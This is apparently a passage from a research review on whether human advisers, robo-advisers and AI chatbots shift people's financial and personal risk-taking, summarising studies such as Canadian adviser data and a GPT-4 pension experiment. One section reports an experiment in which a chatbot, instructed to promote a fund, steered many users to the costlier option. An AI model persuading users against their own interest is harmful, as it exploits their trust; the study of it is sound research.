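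The conversational style changed how human-like the chatbot seemed, the photograph had a smaller and borderline effect, and the name made no difference. None of the three detectably affected trust. Reani and colleagues still conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. They rely on correlations between people's answers. People who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence saw less risk. Someone who already likes chatbots might give all of these answers, whatever the design.

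Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like saw slightly more risk, not less. The most human-like design scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most machine-like one, on a seven-point scale. Even if the overall correlation were entirely causal, that difference would change perceived risk by only about 0.05 points out of seven. Participants also never had to invest anything, so the experiment cannot show whether "David" would have led them to take more risk than a numbered bot.

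## What have human and automated financial advisers done to clients' risk-taking?

Human financial advisers are the closest precedent for AI assistants that differ in their willingness to take risks, and records of clients' portfolios show what people did with real money. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients in *Retail Financial Advice* (2017). The advisers sold mutual funds and could recommend trades, but they could place a trade only if the client agreed.

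Advisers recorded each new client's risk tolerance, investment horizon, financial knowledge, income and wealth. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% of their portfolios in shares, and the most tolerant held about 80%. Yet all the recorded attributes together explained only 12% of the variation in this percentage between clients. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and the attributes and the adviser's identity together explained 30%.

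Foerster and colleagues measured the adviser's part with *adviser fixed effects*. Their model splits each client's portfolio into four parts:

percentage in shares = effect of the client's attributes + effect of the year + adviser's fixed effect + unexplained remainder

Suppose clients of a certain age, income and risk tolerance usually hold 65% in shares, but one adviser's clients of that kind hold 75%. If the adviser's other clients also hold about 10 percentage points more in shares than their attributes predict, the adviser's fixed effect is about +10 points.

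Advisers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ranking differed by 20 percentage points. In a 2014 version of the paper, Foerster and colleagues compare this difference to the one between clients with "low to moderate" and "high" risk tolerance. Some of it is probably noise, because the median adviser had only 24 clients and a few unusual ones can shift the estimate.

### Did bold clients choose bold advisers?

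A fixed effect captures anything an adviser's clients have in common, so advisers would also seem influential if risk-loving people simply chose risk-loving advisers.

Two patterns in the data count against this explanation. Clients' recorded attributes predicted their portfolios about equally well whether or not the model included the advisers, which would be surprising if people chose advisers based on those attributes. Adviser effects also mattered as much for advisers whose clients varied widely as for those whose clients were similar.

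Clients and advisers could still match on unrecorded traits. Foerster and colleagues therefore followed clients who switched advisers because theirs had died, retired or left the business, not because they wanted more or less risk. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held.

Some of the same clients had more than one adviser, which allowed a stricter test. The researchers could estimate a fixed effect for each of these clients, which accounts for every lasting trait, recorded or not. In the 2014 version, client effects alone explained 31.3% of the variation, and adding adviser effects raised this to 47.5%. The researchers counted only new investments, because charges for selling early can lock clients into funds that a previous adviser picked.

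Few of these clients seem to have looked for a like-minded replacement. In a draft of a related study that used data from two of the same firms, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) found that 85% of clients who lost an adviser stayed with the firm. Of those who stayed, 87% went to the same new adviser as the old adviser's other clients. The evidence that advisers change how much risk their clients take is therefore strong.

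### Do advisers pass on their own taste for risk?

More than half of the advisers also invested through their own firm, so Foerster and colleagues could compare their portfolios with their clients'. After accounting for client attributes, they found that clients held about 2.5 percentage points more in shares for every 10 points more that their adviser held. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found a similar tendency among 190 private-bank advisers who all advised the same ten client profiles, so clients being paired with like-minded advisers can't explain their result.

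The researchers saw portfolios but not the advice itself, so the 2.5 points combine how closely recommendations matched advisers' own portfolios with how far clients followed them. If clients followed the recommendations in full, an adviser who held 10 points more in shares recommended only 2.5 points more. If clients moved halfway towards the advice, that adviser recommended 5 points more.

An adviser's own portfolio depends on their forecasts of returns as well as their taste for risk. Advisers' own holdings, age and gender together explained only 14.9% of the variation in adviser fixed effects. Advisers aged 60 or over put about 10 percentage points more of their clients' money into shares than the youngest advisers did, though older advisers did not take more risk with their own money. Foerster and colleagues suggest that commissions may play a part, since equity funds pay higher commissions,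 and that advisers near retirement may worry less about their reputation. The 20-point spread between advisers therefore measures their total influence on clients, and probably only part of it comes from their risk attitudes.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses data on more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. The advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients' money. They bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive funds whose managers pick investments, and diversified too little. Commissions, which critics often blame for bad advice, therefore probably don't fully explain it. After fees, advisers and clients both earned about 3% a year less than a passive portfolio with similar exposure to market risks.

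Advisers who left the industry kept the same investment habits, even though they no longer had clients to persuade. This suggests that they didn't hold poor funds just to make their sales pitches more convincing.

The correlation between an adviser's trading habits and their clients' was modest, ranging from 0.12 to 0.31 depending on the habit. Individual purchases also overlapped. In the 2018 draft, when an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one client also bought it for the first time in the same month. Random pairings of advisers with other advisers' clients produced few such matches.

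The Canadian advisers show that an adviser with no wish to exploit anyone can still pass on a mistaken belief, which people will miss if they examine only the adviser's incentives. A language model's advice is therefore not necessarily neutral just because the model earns no commission.

### "Money doctors" and the decision to invest at all

The economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed that people hire financial advisers partly for reassurance. In their "money doctors" account, many people find investing frightening and would rather keep their money in the bank. A trusted adviser makes the risk easier to bear, much as a trusted doctor makes treatment less frightening. Clients may accept high fees and mediocre returns because they are also paying for that reassurance.

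If this is right, having an adviser should lead people to take more risk. People with advisers are richer and better educated, so comparing them with people without advisers would not show this. *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a change in Canadian rules. From 2001, mutual fund dealers and their advisers outside Quebec had to register with an industry body and meet stricter standards. The share of households using an adviser, roughly 40% before the change, fell by about 4 percentage points relative to Quebec.

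The researchers attributed any accompanying change in investments to the loss of advisers. They estimated that having an adviser raises the proportion of savings in risky assets by 30 percentage points. To get this figure, they divided the average fall in that proportion across all households by the share of households that lost an adviser. If 4% lost an adviser, an average fall of about 1.2 points gives an effect of about 30 points.

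This makes the estimate fragile. Anything else that moved average holdings by about a point in Quebec but not elsewhere would distort it, and Canadian share prices were falling at the time. The estimate also applies only to households for which having an adviser depended on the rule change.

Most of the effect came from people who would otherwise have stayed out of the market. Having an adviser raised the chance of owning any risky assets by 59 percentage points (standard error 15.5). Among households that already owned some, the estimate was a fall of 12 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

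The account also predicts that trust matters most when markets are frightening. Linnainmaa and colleagues measured trust by how long a client had been with an adviser. Among clients of the same adviser, those who had been there longest held about 7 percentage points more in risky assets than the newest. Some clients had to start again with someone new because their adviser left the business before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. They were 8 percentage points less likely to stay invested throughout the crisis. This fits the idea that trusted advisers reassure their clients, though changing advisers may disrupt a client's plans in other ways.

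These results are about the difference between having an adviser and having none, which has little to do with any one adviser's taste for risk. Two AI assistants could both persuade a nervous saver to buy shares for the first time, and an experiment that only compared them with each other would find no difference.

### Do people take more risk after joining a robo-adviser?

Clients also tend to hold more in shares after joining a robo-adviser, even though it has no portfolio of its own and no personal rapport with them. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studied a service that a large French asset manager introduced for employee savings plans in 2017. Savers answer questions about their risk aversion, financial knowledge, age and investment horizon, and the program then proposes a mix of the funds their employer already offers. They can accept or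 ignore the proposal. The program emails subscribers if their portfolio later drifts too far from the target.

Signing up was voluntary, so subscribers may have been planning to take more risk anyway. Bianchi and Brière compared them with "robo-curious" savers, who were interested enough to start signing up but never subscribed. They subtracted the change in the curious savers' portfolios from the change in subscribers' portfolios over the same period. They report that the equity share rose by 3%, apparently meaning percentage points, from an average of 22%.

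This comparison is much better than one with all other employees, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because savers saw the program's proposal before deciding whether to subscribe. If those who liked the idea of more shares accepted and those who disliked it backed out, the groups would differ in how willing they already were to hold more shares.

The alerts provide cleaner evidence because Bianchi and Brière knew the rule that triggered them and could work out when the curious savers would have received one. The gap between subscribers' actual and target equity exposure averaged 6.2 points, and alerted subscribers closed 4.6 points more of it than those savers did. That is about three-quarters of the gap, well above the typical weight on advice of 0.39 in judge-adviser experiments. But subscribers had already agreed to the target, so the alert only had to remind them of it.

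Clients were less likely to follow the program during the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020. Returning to the target after share prices fall usually means buying shares, so this was when the program's advice would have felt most frightening. The money-doctors account would predict this drop in uptake for an adviser that cannot reassure anyone, but Bianchi and Brière did not test that explanation.

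Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, found a larger change at a German bank, where clients who joined a robo-adviser raised their share of risky assets by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6%. The bank had advertised the service to randomly chosen clients at different times. Clients who joined soon after hearing from the bank were less likely to have chosen the timing themselves, and their share changed at least as much as that of the others. But clients told the robo-adviser how much risk they would accept, so they may have asked for part of the increase.

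A robo-adviser's attitude to risk, if it has one, lies in the formula that turns a client's answers into a portfolio. The formula's designers had to decide, for example, how much a "moderate" investor should hold in shares. Neither study varied the formula, so neither can separate the effect of the designers' risk preferences from the effects of easier investing, regular reminders or the clients' own wishes.

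### Giving advice and carrying it out

In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) avoided self-selection by assigning people at random. They first measured the risk attitudes of 1,000 people in the UK by having them choose between five lotteries. Of these people, 742 then managed an imaginary £50 for ten weeks, and the researchers paid 100 of them the final value of their portfolios.

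One group had no help. For a second group, an algorithm used each person's lottery choice to recommend a portfolio each week. For a third group, the algorithm applied its recommendation automatically unless the person overrode it.

The investments were deliberately extreme. A cash-like asset lost 10% every week, while a risky one had a one-third chance of gaining 180% and otherwise lost 90%. From the fourth week, a second risky asset had the same odds but paid off at different times, so holding equal amounts of both reduced risk.

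| Outcome | No advice | Advice only | Automatic implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 38.65% | 25.21% | 0.41% |
| Adjusted the portfolio in the right direction, average over weeks | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The loss in the last row is the gap in certainty equivalent between the best strategy for a person's measured risk attitude and what they did. This treats the result of the five-lottery test as accurate, so a person who overrode the algorithm because their result was wrong would appear to have made a mistake.

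Advice alone removed almost half of the loss, and automatic implementation removed about half of what remained. Much of the second improvement probably came from inertia, because people who did nothing kept what they already had in the first two groups but received the recommended portfolio in the third.

The near-disappearance of all-cash portfolios could reflect only a small increase in risk-taking. From the fourth week, the algorithm recommended that the most cautious people keep 93% in the cash-like asset. Someone who moved from 100% to 93% would no longer count as holding only cash, despite taking very little extra risk.

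Automation mattered much less for the French savers. Bianchi and Brière estimate that automatic adjustment would have added only about 0.025% a year to subscribers' returns. Subscribers had chosen the service and were alerted when an adjustment mattered, and ordinary funds do not lose 90% in a week, so adjusting late cost them little.

Lambrecht and colleagues' algorithm had no risk attitude of its own, because it was designed to match each participant's. The experiment therefore measures the effect of product design, in particular whether an adviser only makes a recommendation or also carries it out. A chatbot that answers questions is closest to the advice-only group. If the user lets it place trades, its choices could become the default, and any leaning towards risk would affect people who never get round to objecting.

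### More in shares can still mean less risk

According to Lambrecht and colleagues' review of earlier work, a 2024 study by Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus found that robo-advice moved investors out of individual stocks and actively managed funds and into low-cost index funds. This lowered *idiosyncratic risk*, the part of a portfolio's risk that comes from particular companies or sectors and that diversification can remove.

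Suppose one saver holds half their money in a few companies and the rest in cash. The market contributes a volatility of 15% to the shares, and events at those companies contribute 20%. If the two sources are unrelated, their squares add up:

volatility of the shares = √(15² + 20²) = 25%

The whole portfolio then has a volatility of 0.5 × 25% = 12.5%. After advice to diversify, company-specific volatility falls to 5%, and the shares' total volatility to √(15² + 5²), or about 15.8%. The saver could then raise the portion held in shares from 50% to 70% and still take less risk than before, because the portfolio's volatility would be about 11.1%.

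Loos and colleagues also found that clients both held more risky assets and spread them more widely. Human advisers can have the opposite effect on diversification. In the 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that clients of advisers in the top tenth for idiosyncratic risk had over 50% more of it than clients of advisers in the bottom tenth. An evaluation of AI advice that recorded only the percentage in shares would miss changes in diversification, so it could classify an assistant as bold when its users' portfolios had become safer.

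### Changing the order of the answers

Advisers must measure a client's risk attitude before they can fit advice to it, and small details of a questionnaire can affect the result. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 3,100 experienced American investors and asked how large a fall they could tolerate in a $100,000 investment over a year. The share who chose the largest fall, 40%, was 28% when that option was at the bottom of the list and 39% when it was at the top.

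They then ran a trial with a leading Chinese robo-adviser, whose clients answer 11 questions and receive a score from 18 to 89. The score places them in one of five risk categories. Half of the 7,141 participants saw the answers listed from most cautious to boldest, and the other half saw them in reverse. The version each person saw depended only on whether their account number was odd or even, so their personal characteristics could not have affected the assignment.

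Putting the boldest answers first raised the average score by 3.35 points (standard error 0.31). That is a small change on a scale of this length, but it raised the share of clients in the top category from 48% to 57% because the average score was 67 and the top category began at 69.

The category could then affect investments in two ways. First, its name was a strong hint about which strategy to choose. The company told people in the top category, "Your risk profile is Aggressive", and sold a strategy called Aggressive, which had a target of 47% in shares, compared with 24% for the strategy called Stable. Second, the rules stopped people from buying products riskier than their category allowed unless they retook the questionnaire.

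Among the 1,746 people who bought any of the robo-adviser's strategies during the study, those who had first seen the boldest answers put about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy, or 12% of the average purchase. The standard error is 1,660 yuan, so the result is only just statistically significant.

The reversed order also made people 2.5 percentage points less likely to invest in these strategies at all (standard error 1.05). Yan and colleagues suggest that it steered some people towards a strategy they found too risky, so they didn't invest. The compliance rules can't explain the drop, because a higher category removes restrictions.

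This second effect makes the first harder to interpret. About 26% of people who saw the original order invested, compared with about 23% who saw the reverse. If the people put off by the reverse order would mostly have bought the safer strategies, the average amount in the Aggressive strategy would rise among the remaining investors even if none of them had changed their mind. There is no reasonable doubt about the effect on risk categories or the random assignment, but the 12% could partly reflect which people chose to invest.

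Because nobody's taste for risk changed between the two versions of the questionnaire, the trial isolates the effect of product design. It shows that advice can match a client's stated risk attitude and still depend on something arbitrary in the questionnaire's design. A chatbot that offers a user three answers to "How much could you afford to lose?" could introduce the same bias before it recommends anything. Yan and colleagues propose asking two questions about risk, one with the most risk-tolerant answer first and the other with it last, and averaging the results.

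### What carries over to a general chatbot?

Only the Canadian results show advisers' own leanings producing different portfolios among comparable clients, so they bear most directly on whether an assistant's risk attitude can transfer. The effect may not be the same size for AI assistants. The median Canadian client had been with the same adviser for three years, and the adviser placed the trades, whereas most chatbot users have to act on the advice themselves and can ask another assistant within a minute. Customers in the German savings-bank experiment also followed advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it, so some of human advisers' influence may depend on their being human.

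A leaning of the same size could still have a larger total effect if it came from a popular AI assistant. Thousands of Canadian advisers leaned in different directions, so the bold and the cautious partly offset each other across the population. One assistant can advise millions of people with the same leaning, which would shift average risk-taking.

Chatbots also often have less information about the user than robo-advisers do. A robo-adviser recommends a portfolio only after the client has answered its questions, however imperfect those are. A chatbot will often answer straight away, although most of the requests for investment advice that Choukhmane and colleagues collected did not mention risk. When a user doesn't say how much loss they can bear, the assistant has to make an assumption, and this is when its own risk attitude can most affect the answer.

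## How much of an AI's caution or boldness reaches the user's decision?

Choi and colleagues measured how much of an AI's caution or boldness reaches users' decisions by randomly assigning 400 South Korean employees to receive bold or cautious AI advice about a pension. The participants were aged 35 to 55 and had workplace pensions in which employees choose the investments and bear any losses.

Each participant first divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. A table listed each product's past returns, risk grade and volatility, which was 0.09% for a product that guarantees the capital and 28% for the most volatile fund. Participants then saw the table again, with columns showing their own portfolio and an AI's recommendation, and chose a final portfolio.

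The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024. The researchers asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive portfolio had 60% in the five products graded high or very high risk, while GPT-4o's conservative portfolio had 20% in them. Participants knew the advice came from an AI but not which one, and half also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

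Participants received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (at most about $20), depending on the simulated growth of their final portfolio up to age 60.

### Placing a portfolio between two recommendations

When advice is a single percentage, as in the saver example, pass-through is a simple fraction. To compare portfolios of eleven products, Choi and colleagues drew a straight line from the conservative recommendation to the aggressive one and gave every portfolio a position along it:

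position = (A − C) · (P − C) / |A − C|²

A and C are the lists of percentages in the aggressive and conservative recommendations, and P is the list for the portfolio being measured. The dot means multiplying two lists' entries for each product and adding up the results. The bottom of the fraction, A − C multiplied by itself in this way, is 1,350. The conservative recommendation has a position of 0 and the aggressive one a position of 1.

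For example, the aggressive recommendation puts 10 percentage points less in Product 1, which guarantees the capital, than the conservative one does, and 25 points more in Product 11, a very risky fund. Someone who moves 10% of their balance from Product 1 to Product 11 therefore raises their position by (10 × 10 + 10 × 25) / 1,350, or about 0.26.

A portfolio's position shows which recommendation it resembles, but not exactly how risky it is. Product 3 has a volatility of 6% and Product 10 a volatility of 28%, yet the aggressive recommendation allocates five points less to each than the conservative one does. A saver could take much more risk by moving money from Product 3 to Product 10 without changing position, so the researchers also compared the volatility and other features of the final portfolios directly.

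### About 37% of the gap reached the final portfolios

Savers who saw the aggressive recommendation ended 0.368 further along the line than those who saw the conservative one, after adjusting for where they started. This is the pass-through, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.303 to 0.433. The results for individual features were similar:

| Feature of the portfolio | Gap between the recommendations | Gap between final portfolios | Share passed through |
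|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return per year | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Money in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Money in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |

The expected returns are extrapolated from three years of past returns, so they are a weak guide to what these savers would earn. The extra risk is more certain, because a fund's volatility is usually easier to predict than its return.

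Choi and colleagues also compared *Sharpe ratios*. A portfolio's Sharpe ratio is its return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, which measures return per unit of risk. The aggressive recommendation's ratio was 0.071 lower than the conservative one's. If 37% of that gap had passed through, savers who saw the aggressive recommendation would have ended with a ratio about 0.026 lower than those who saw the conservative one. Their ratio was instead 0.012 higher, with a standard error of 0.012, so although the advice changed how much risk savers took, the researchers detected no change in their expected return per unit of risk.

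This comparison assumes that the products' returns are unrelated, which is unlikely for funds that invest in the same markets. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between products, the aggressive recommendation would have had the higher Sharpe ratio.

After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, people who made a change moved about halfway to it. When those who made no change are counted as zero, the average weight on advice was 0.41, almost the same as the 0.39 typical of judge-adviser experiments. This average can be slightly higher than the pass-through because it counts everyone equally, so someone who fully adopts advice that was already close to their own plan raises it without changing their portfolio much.

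Participants might also have changed their portfolios simply because they had a second look. To check this, the researchers tested whether participants moved towards the recommendation they had not seen. Product by product, participants closed about 37% of the gap to the recommendation they saw and, after accounting for this, none of the gap to the other one.

27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about this belief after the final choice, so some people may have adopted it to justify ignoring the advice.

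Pass-through was 0.41 when the recommendation came with reasons and 0.32 when it did not. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.22, so reasons could still matter quite a lot. Bad reasons may have a larger effect. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett varied the quality of the AI's justifications for moral advice in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice.

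### Does the 37% apply to today's assistants?

In the audit of invented clients, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended holding about six percentage points more in shares, on average, than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. If 37% of this gap carried through to users' decisions, the two assistants' users would differ by only about two points on average. But if one assistant recommended 60% in shares and the other recommended 90% to the same client, the difference in the client's decision would be about 11 points.

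This calculation extends the estimate well beyond the pension experiment, which tested only one pair of recommendations. The pass-through could differ for another pair, especially if one recommendation were so bold that people dismissed it. The estimate also covers the whole difference in advice, whether it came from the models' risk attitudes or their forecasts.

The imaginary balance and small bonus could bias the result in either direction. People may follow advice more readily when their own savings are not at stake, or they may rely on it more when a decision matters, as Harvey and Fischer's experienced participants did.

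Participants also couldn't talk to the AI. An assistant that answered a saver's objections might pass on more of its caution or boldness, although conversation may also make cautious and bold assistants' advice more similar.

The experiment gave everyone advice, so it could not measure how far either recommendation moved people compared with no advice. The average first portfolio had a volatility of about 7.5%, compared with 3.3% for the conservative recommendation and 9.6% for the aggressive one, so following the conservative advice required a larger change from the average saver. If savers who received that advice moved further, this would not prove that cautious advice is more persuasive.

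### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

A company could also build a chatbot to push users towards a particular product. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how well this works when one of two funds is better for the user.

Their participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to pay into an index fund each time. Only then did they see the exact fees of two funds that track the same index. Fund A takes 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B takes 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. For regular payments of the same size, the formula is:

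final value = (payment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth factor

The growth factor depends on the index and is the same for both funds, so the other two terms determine which fund is better. With a payment of 50, fund A gives (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and fund B gives (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, before growth. With a payment of 100, fund A gives 89.2 and fund B gives 91.2. Fund B is better for payments above about 67.

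Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. Others first chatted with GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. For some of them, the researchers presented the chatbot as their bank's and explained that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. A further group chatted with a human participant who earned £2.50 if they chose a particular fund. The table shows how many people chose the better fund in each case:

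| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the other. Greubel and colleagues compared the human advisers with the bank's chatbot, since both had a known financial interest. The chatbot's effect was larger than the human advisers' by 9.9 points when the advice was helpful and by 13.6 points when it was harmful. In a smaller test, people who reported working as financial advisers did better than the other human advisers but not as well as the chatbot.

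Knowing about the bank's financial interest did not detectably weaken the chatbot's influence. But the investors did not know which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for it.

These effects are large, but they do not show that a risk attitude transferred from the chatbot to the participants. The better fund pays more whichever way the index moves, so investors should choose it whatever their attitude to risk. Participants had also decided how much to risk before they received any advice. The chatbot promoted a fund because it was instructed to, regardless of what it would otherwise have recommended.

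The experiment is still useful for judging how persuasive a chatbot can be. Switching which fund the chatbot recommended changed the choices of about 53% of people, a pass-through of 0.53. That is higher than in the pension experiment, perhaps because the chatbot argued its case in a live conversation and most people had no settled opinion about the fees. Checking its arguments was also hardly worth the effort, because the worse fund cost people at most about 9 pence on average, given the fees and the odds of the index rising.

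An assistant that argued as hard for a bold investment might change risk-taking just as much. But an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to win the argument, and it may give way when a user disagrees.

### Risk-taking games with a robot and a chatbot

Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, measured the effect of encouragement on risk-taking itself. Their participants, 180 psychology students, inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump added a penny, which the student could collect at any time, but if the balloon burst, the money for that balloon was lost. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th. A student who plans to stop after *k* pumps therefore earns this much per balloon on average:

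average earnings in pence = k × (1 − k/128)

This gives 23p for 30 pumps, about 30p for 50 pumps and a maximum of 32p for 64 pumps.

One group of students played a balloon-pumping game alone. A second played beside a humanoid robot that only gave the instructions. For a third group, the robot also made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a student stopped before 50 pumps or a balloon burst. The median student in this third group pumped 23% more than the median student who played alone, and 22% more than the one with the quiet robot.

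The students who heard the robot's encouragement burst more balloons, but they also earned more money. The robot only questioned people who stopped before 50 pumps, and pumping more raises average earnings up to 64 pumps. Students may have taken its remarks as a hint that the balloons usually last longer than they had assumed. In that case, the robot corrected their beliefs about the odds without making anyone more willing to take risks.

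The researchers' main statistical test probably makes the increase in pumping look more certain than it is, because it allows for less variation between people than such games usually show. They used a more conventional test for the difference in earnings, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.02 compared with playing alone).

The experiment is reasonable evidence that a machine's encouragement can increase risk-taking in a game. It is weak evidence about AI assistants, because most of the students were women and the robot repeated scripted lines in a laboratory, where students may have taken the lines for the researchers' wishes. No robot urged caution, so the experiment can't show whether cautious remarks work as well as bold ones.

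A later experiment, *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, had a similar result. Its 56 participants inflated balloons more with a robot than without one. But they all played without the robot first, so practice could explain the change.

For a master's thesis, Seabra (2024) tested a chatbot with 138 people in a different game, the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task. In the usual version, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box adds the same amount of money, but one contains a bomb that wipes out all the earnings. A risk-neutral player would open 50 boxes, which gives the highest average payoff.

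Only 6% of people who played alone made the risk-neutral choice, compared with 28% of those the chatbot helped. If the two groups were the same size, that is about 4 people against 19. The chatbot may have worked out the best number for them, as reasoning models do with small gambles. The result suggests that a chatbot can bring people's choices closer to the calculated answer, but it is weak evidence about whether they take on its risk attitude, because Seabra did not compare a bold chatbot with a cautious one.

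In both games, a loss made people without an AI more cautious, but not those with the encouraging robot or the chatbot. Students who played the balloon game alone pumped less after a balloon burst, and people without the chatbot became more cautious in the second round if the first had gone badly. Seabra suggests that people may feel less responsible for a loss when they share the decision with an AI. The balloon game gives some reason to doubt this, because students with the quiet robot didn't clearly cut back after a burst either, and that robot had given them no advice they could blame.

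### Following advice about health and careers

Far more people ask AI about health and careers than about gambles. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship question of their own with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

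Of the participants who discussed health, 73% followed the advice, as did 71% of those who discussed relationships and 65% of those who discussed careers. People did not seem to be much more careful when more was at stake. Another model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and even in the two highest categories, more than 60% of people said they had followed it.

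Luettgau and colleagues also gave the model personal details about half of the people who discussed a personal question. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but commercial assistants may remember far more about their users than this trial collected in its short questionnaires.

These figures are self-reported, and someone who made one small change may have answered yes. In the pension experiment, about 77% of savers moved at least some way towards the recommendation, very close to Luettgau and colleagues' 75.6%, but only 37% of the gap between the recommendations carried over to their portfolios.

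Some people may also have already planned to do what the model recommended before they asked it. The trial offers a little evidence against this, since people were more likely to follow advice they found surprising. But the researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so other differences between the conversations could explain the pattern.

The trial did not measure whether the advice was bold or cautious. A high rate of following advice would make both kinds more influential. If 70% of people followed advice to resign and 70% followed advice to stay, the choice of assistant would greatly affect their decisions only if the assistants gave different advice and people would not have made the same choices without it.

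### Does the person's own attitude change?

Advice can change a person's choice without changing their attitude to risk. Experiments in which people watch someone else gamble come closer to testing whether the attitude itself can change, because the observers get no advice.

*Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences* (Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) combined such an experiment with brain scans. As Caltech describes it, 24 volunteers repeatedly chose between a sure $10 and a gamble. They also watched another player, really a computer program, make similar choices, and predicted what that player would do. Volunteers gambled more after watching a bold player. They never saw how the gambles turned out, so they could not have learned that gambling paid off.

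The scans showed a change in how the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, responded to the riskiness of a gamble. The researchers found no such change in how the brain represented a gamble's average payoff. This fits a change in attitude to risk better than a change in beliefs about the odds, though 24 people is a small sample for linking brain activity to behaviour.

*Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (Pan, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shift in 40 people and in a preregistered replication with 61. Each participant watched one cautious player and one bold player. Under the original experiment's formula, the cautious player would value an even chance of $20 at about $7 and the bold one at about $14. Participants moved towards both, but they moved a larger fraction of the way to the cautious player.

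When participants knew the odds, cautious players influenced them more than bold players did. If AI advice worked the same way, cautious assistants would change their users more than bold ones. In a companion experiment that hid part of the odds, participants also moved towards the players they watched, but the researchers found no reliable difference between cautious and bold players. This second result may be more relevant to advice, since nobody knows the exact odds of a career change or a stock market fall.

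It is unclear how long such shifts last. Pan and colleagues measured them in sessions that alternated between watching and choosing, so participants made their choices soon after seeing the other player's. Participants also earned money for predicting the other player's choices correctly, which gave them a reason to study that player more closely than most people study an adviser.

In the pension experiment, participants rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 after making their final choice. Choi and colleagues used this rating to check that the groups were comparable, but because it came after the advice, it is also a rough test of whether the advice changed people's attitude to risk. The two recommendations had led people to choose clearly different portfolios, but the average rating was between 5.05 and 5.19 in all four groups, with no detectable difference between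 them (p = 0.97).

Similarly, in the balloon game, students who had heard the robot's encouragement did not rate themselves as more willing to take risks than the other students did. A single self-rating could easily miss a small change, but in both experiments people's choices changed more visibly than their descriptions of themselves.

A temporary effect could still matter for someone who consults the same assistant before every important decision. Their choices would keep reflecting the assistant's caution or boldness even if their own attitude to risk never changed.

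### Why do some experiments find large effects and others none?

The effect on people's choices depends on how much the advice differs and how much of that difference carries over into their decisions. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the AI and the human advisers gave almost the same advice. Greubel and colleagues' chatbots recommended opposite funds, the largest difference possible in a choice between two options.

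Comparing the average choices of advised and unadvised people can hide an effect when advice moves people in opposite directions. Suppose one saver plans to hold 20% in shares and another 80%, and an assistant recommends 50% to both. If each gives the advice a weight of 0.4, moving 40% of the way toward it, they end at 32% and 68%. Their average is still 50%, so a study that looked only at the average would find no effect, even though the gap between the two savers had shrunk from 60 points to 36.

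How strongly people hold their own views probably matters too. More than a third of Greubel and colleagues' participants chose the worse fund without help, so many were probably unsure and open to argument. The French robo-adviser's explanatory chart may have had so little effect because many clients had already made up their minds.

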